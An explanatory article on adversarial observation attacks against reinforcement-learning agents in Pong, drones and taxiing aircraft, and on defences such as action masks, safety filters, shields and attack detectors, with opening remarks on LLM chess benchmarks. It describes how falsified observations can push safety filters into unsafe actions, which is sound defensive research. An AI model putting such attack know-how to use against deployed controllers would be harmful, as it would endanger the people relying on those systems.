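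For the two-player games, Lou and colleagues don't separate forfeits from other losses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro played without a harness. Some of Flash's wins may therefore have come from Pro's illegal moves. A match in which both models used the harness would show which chooses better moves.

Ordinary GRPO, like *VAM*, had the full list of legal moves in its prompt, so *VAM*'s improvement on puzzles came mainly from trying more moves.

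The figures in *ChessBench* don't fit well with its claim that illegal moves explain weak play. GPT-5.4 followed the rules most reliably, but its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 1029, compared with 1149 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With that 120-point lead, Gemini would be expected to score about 67 percent against GPT-5.4. In *LLM CHESS*, the low setting of o3 never forfeited against the random player but reached a rating of only 758 against a chess engine. The average Chess.com player is rated 611.

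## Pong under attack: what forbidding impossible actions protects against

An agent can choose badly because of its training or because an attacker falsifies what it observes. A mask or filter limits what the attacker can make the agent do. How much this helps depends on which actions the constraint forbids and where its information comes from.

### Small changes to the screen

In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues (a different Huang from the μRTS studies) showed that an attacker can mislead trained Atari agents by slightly changing the pixels they receive. In Pong, the altered picture looks almost the same to a person, but it causes the agent to move its paddle the wrong way and miss the ball.

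*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) shows that an attacker can apply one fixed pattern, prepared in advance, to every image. The pattern cut the scores of three types of agent in Breakout, Freeway and Pong by up to 100 percent, even when it changed no input value by more than 0.01 (1 percent of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1).

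Such attacks still work. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that coordinates its changes over time to lower the agent's total reward. It matched or beat the main earlier attacks on Atari games, simulated control tasks and a football game, although its lead over the previous reward-based attacks was only about 3 percent.

An agent's score doesn't always reveal an attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies found controllers could meet their safety limits in ordinary tests but break them under attack without earning less reward.

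The attacker's problem is also easier in theory. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is itself an MDP, so standard planning methods can solve it efficiently. Once the attacker can falsify observations, finding the best defence is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known efficient method solves every case.

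### What a mask takes away from the attacker

Suppose an attacker can make the agent take any action that the mask allows. At a single step, the attacker can then push the agent's expected reward down to

min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over the valid actions a in A(s)

A mask raises this minimum only if the worst action is invalid, which never happens in the five-position Pong model. At position 4, the top, "up" does the same as "stay", so removing it leaves the minimum unchanged. In the middle of the field, the mask removes nothing. If the ball is about to arrive at position 2 and the paddle is already there, a single "up" or "down" loses the point, and both are valid actions.

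The same holds over a whole game. From each position, the paddle can reach the same next positions with and without the mask, so any path that the attacker could force on an unmasked paddle is also possible with a masked one.

The mask can stop a weaker attack that relies on the forbidden action. Suppose the agent is at the top and estimates "down" at 0.90 and the other two actions at 0.81. A false image that raises only the estimate for "up", to 0.95, would keep an agent without the mask at the top, while an agent with the mask would correctly move down. But the attacker could target "stay" instead, so forbidding impossible moves gives almost no protection in Pong.

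A mask protects much more when invalid actions have serious consequences. In a chess match where an illegal move forfeits the game, one well-chosen false observation could make an unmasked agent lose. With a mask, the attacker has to induce a legal blunder, and may need several if the agent's position is strong. The benefit is largest when the agent controls machinery. If switching off a heater by mistake costs 10 in lost production and overheating it costs 10,000 in repairs, a mask that forbids further heating near the limit reduces the worst loss from one wrong action from 10,000 to 10, although the attacker can still disrupt production.

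The position of the constraint matters too. McMahan and colleagues also consider attackers who change an action after the agent has chosen it. A mask can't stop this because it is applied before the agent chooses, but a safety filter placed right before the motor could block the altered command.

### When the constraint uses the false observation

The heater's mask works only if its temperature reading is correct. A constraint that uses the same falsified observation as the agent can itself cause harm.

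In Pong, suppose the paddle is at position 3 and the ball is heading for position 4, but the false image shows the paddle already at 4. A mask computed from this image forbids "up", the one move that would save the point. Without the mask, an agent that remembered its earlier moves might still have moved up.

A false reading can also make a filter allow a harmful action. The rolling ball with a limit at position 10 has to brake at once if it is at position 5 with a velocity of 3. If the sensor is off by one and reports position 4, the filter calculates that coasting would take the ball to 7, from where it could just stop in time, so it lets the agent coast. The ball actually rolls to 8, from where it can no longer stop in time.

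Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, demonstrated this on a real drone. It flew within a square area 6 metres wide, with an ordinary safety filter meant to keep it inside. They falsified one of its position readings in four separate ways, by freezing it, adding noise, rescaling it or shifting it. The drone left the area in every case except added noise. In simulation, where the shift was smaller, it left in two of the four cases.

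The remedy uses two copies of each position and velocity reading, eight in total, and assumes the attacker controls at most one. The program leaves out each reading in turn and calculates where the drone could be from the other seven. If those seven disagree by more than normal noise allows, it discards that combination. It then accepts only commands that are safe for every remaining possibility, and tells the drone to stop moving if it finds none. With this filter, the drone stayed safe under all four attacks.

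The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the second set of readings was a software copy of the first and matched it exactly until the attack began. Independent sensors would differ slightly even without an attacker. The guarantee also does not apply if the attacker controls two readings.

### Filtering every state the camera might be showing

Duplicate readings are less useful if the agent uses a neural network to work out its position from a camera image, because the attacker can alter the image itself. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead assumes a maximum change to each pixel. Network verification tools calculate guaranteed bounds on what the network could have reported for the original image. The filter widens these bounds by the network's normal error and checks the proposed action against every state within them. If the action could be unsafe in any of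 them, the filter chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the attack steered the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, while the filtered one stayed on it. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1-second time step. In a second task, a vehicle estimated its position from its distance to four landmarks. Under attack, a standard safety filter failed to keep the vehicle inside its area, but the new filter kept it inside in every run shown.

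The guarantee requires a known limit on the attack's strength and, near the edge of the safe set, one direction of control that is safe for every state the aircraft might be in. At one point in the taxiing test, the bounds extended past the edge of the runway and no action passed the check. The filter applied the sharpest possible right turn, which was correct for every position the aircraft might have been in. If the aircraft could have been near either edge, a right turn might have taken it off the runway.

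### Shields that run out of actions

A shield may forbid every action when different possible states require opposite actions. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using a simulated taxiing task. Their perception network returns a set of possible positions and headings that contains the true position and heading with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every member of the set.

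This generally reduced crashes compared with a shield that used a single estimate. But requiring 99 percent certainty or more made the sets larger, and the agent was then very likely to get stuck with no permitted action. The 95 percent figure also depends on new images resembling those used to calibrate the network, and an attacker could deliberately make them different.

The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses earlier observations as well. It tracks a range for the probability of each state. For example, suppose the probability that an aircraft is left of the centre line is between 40 and 60 percent, and the network then reports "left". It gives this report 70 to 90 percent of the time when the aircraft is on the left, and 20 to 40 percent when it is on the right. Bayes' rule raises the probability to between 54 and 87 percent.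 An action that is safe only on the left would pass a safety threshold of 50 percent but not one of 60 percent.

They compared this shield with one that tracks a single probability for each state. In the worst-case tests, they searched for the perception error rates that caused the most failures, within the range that their data allowed. The table gives results at each shield's setting with the fewest failures:

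| Task and errors | Single probability: failed / stuck / completed | Range: failed / stuck / completed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, typical errors | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% |
| Taxiing, worst case | 37.5% / 14% / 48.5% | 27% / 34.5% / 38.5% |
| Obstacle course, typical errors | 16% / 52% / 32% | 6% / 80% / 14% |
| Obstacle course, worst case | 12% / 56% / 32% | 8% / 78% / 14% |

Tracking a range reduced failures in every row, but in three of the four rows the agent also completed fewer runs. In a pole-balancing task where observations nearly identified the state, the simpler shields completed 97 to 99 percent of runs, so the extra caution was unnecessary. Each result comes from 200 runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

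These worst-case tests are milder than a real attack, because the error rates stayed fixed throughout each run, while an attacker could choose a new false image at every step. The formal guarantee also weakens over many steps. Even at the strictest threshold tested, 95 percent per step, the guaranteed chance of getting through 20 steps safely is only about 36 percent (0.95^20).

### Choosing the best worst case in Pong

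A defence can also deal with the false image directly, without forbidding any action. Everett and colleagues add such a defence to a value-based agent that has already finished training. It considers every original image that the attacker could have started from and chooses the action

a* = argmax over a of [ min Q(s, a) over all possible original images s ]

Suppose the screen shows the ball low, but the attacker may have moved it down from one of two higher positions:

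| Action | Ball where shown | Ball slightly higher | Ball much higher | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Stay | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Up | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

An ordinary agent acts on the image it receives and moves down. The defended agent stays, because staying is worth at least 0.3 in all three cases. No action is worth more than 0.9 in any of them, so the defended agent loses at most 0.6 in reward compared with the best action for the true image. The method provides this limit as a certificate, which depends on the network's Q estimates being accurate.

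Everett and colleagues tested the defence in Pong against an attacker that moved the ball down by up to 7 pixels in the image. They ran 50 games for each combination of actual and assumed attack strength. Without the defence, the average score fell as the attack grew stronger. The defence recovered much of that loss and worked best when the assumed strength was close to the actual strength. Assuming a much stronger attack made the agent too cautious and lowered its score again.

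The paddle's size probably helps. In JAXAtari, a 16-pixel paddle can touch a 4-pixel ball at 19 different vertical positions, so one paddle position can cover all eight places where the ball might be. A shift of more than 18 pixels would leave some of those places uncovered.

In Pong, the agent must run the network once for each possible ball position, or eight times for a 7-pixel shift, which a computer can do in parallel. This is feasible only because the attacker can't change anything except the ball's position. The network receives 28,224 pixel values, and if each could rise or fall by one brightness level or stay the same, the number of possible images would have more than 13,000 digits. For such cases, a program can calculate a lower bound on each Q-value instead of checking every image. In a pole-balancing task with a much smaller network, this raised the time per decision from 0.24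 to 0.68 milliseconds. The bounds become looser as the assumed attack grows, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

The Pong result therefore doesn't show that the agent can withstand the pixel changes that Huang and colleagues studied in 2017. A later defence against such changes trains the agent to make similar choices for similar images. Tekgul and Marchal found that this defence became less effective when input values could change by 0.05 or more, and that in Pong their fixed patterns could still completely destroy the agent's performance.

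### Invalid attempts as a warning sign

If false observations lead an agent to attempt invalid actions, those attempts could alert an operator to the attack. A mask would hide this signal. This is an inference from how masks work, not an experimental result.

Attempts at invalid actions would be a weak sign of an attack in Pong. An agent trained without a mask has no reason to avoid pushing into the wall, so it may do so often even when nobody is attacking it. The sign would be more useful where a healthy agent rarely attempts anything invalid. If it did so once in 100 steps on average, and its errors were independent, the chance of ten or more invalid attempts in 100 steps would be less than one in ten million, so a burst like that would justify stopping the machine. A broken sensor or an unfamiliar situation could cause the same burst, but either would also be a good reason to stop.

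A designer could keep the mask and record how much probability the network gives to invalid actions before the mask removes them. This would work only if the network had learned to avoid those actions. In Craftax, agents trained with a mask gave "descend" a high probability in places where it was impossible, so their unmasked scores would raise constant false alarms. With replacement, projection or safety filters, the program can instead count how often it changes the agent's proposed action, which avoids this problem if the agent has learned to propose valid actions.

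Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest a related early warning sign, which they did not test. If the shield has no action left to allow, it could be risky to let the system continue on its own.

Other detectors don't depend on invalid actions. Tekgul and Marchal's Action Distribution Divergence Detector looks for changes in the agent's pattern of actions. They report that it detected all the attacks of this kind known at the time. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, check the observations instead. They train one network to reproduce normal sequences of observations, and treat a large error as a sign of attack. A second network then estimates the original observation so the agent can continue. On simulated robots, this worked about as well as training the agent under attack, and didn't reduce performance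 when there was no attack.

Both approaches could catch an attacker who makes a Pong agent choose wrong but valid moves, which a count of invalid attempts would miss. An attacker who knew about the count could avoid invalid actions, and in Pong this would not hinder the attack.
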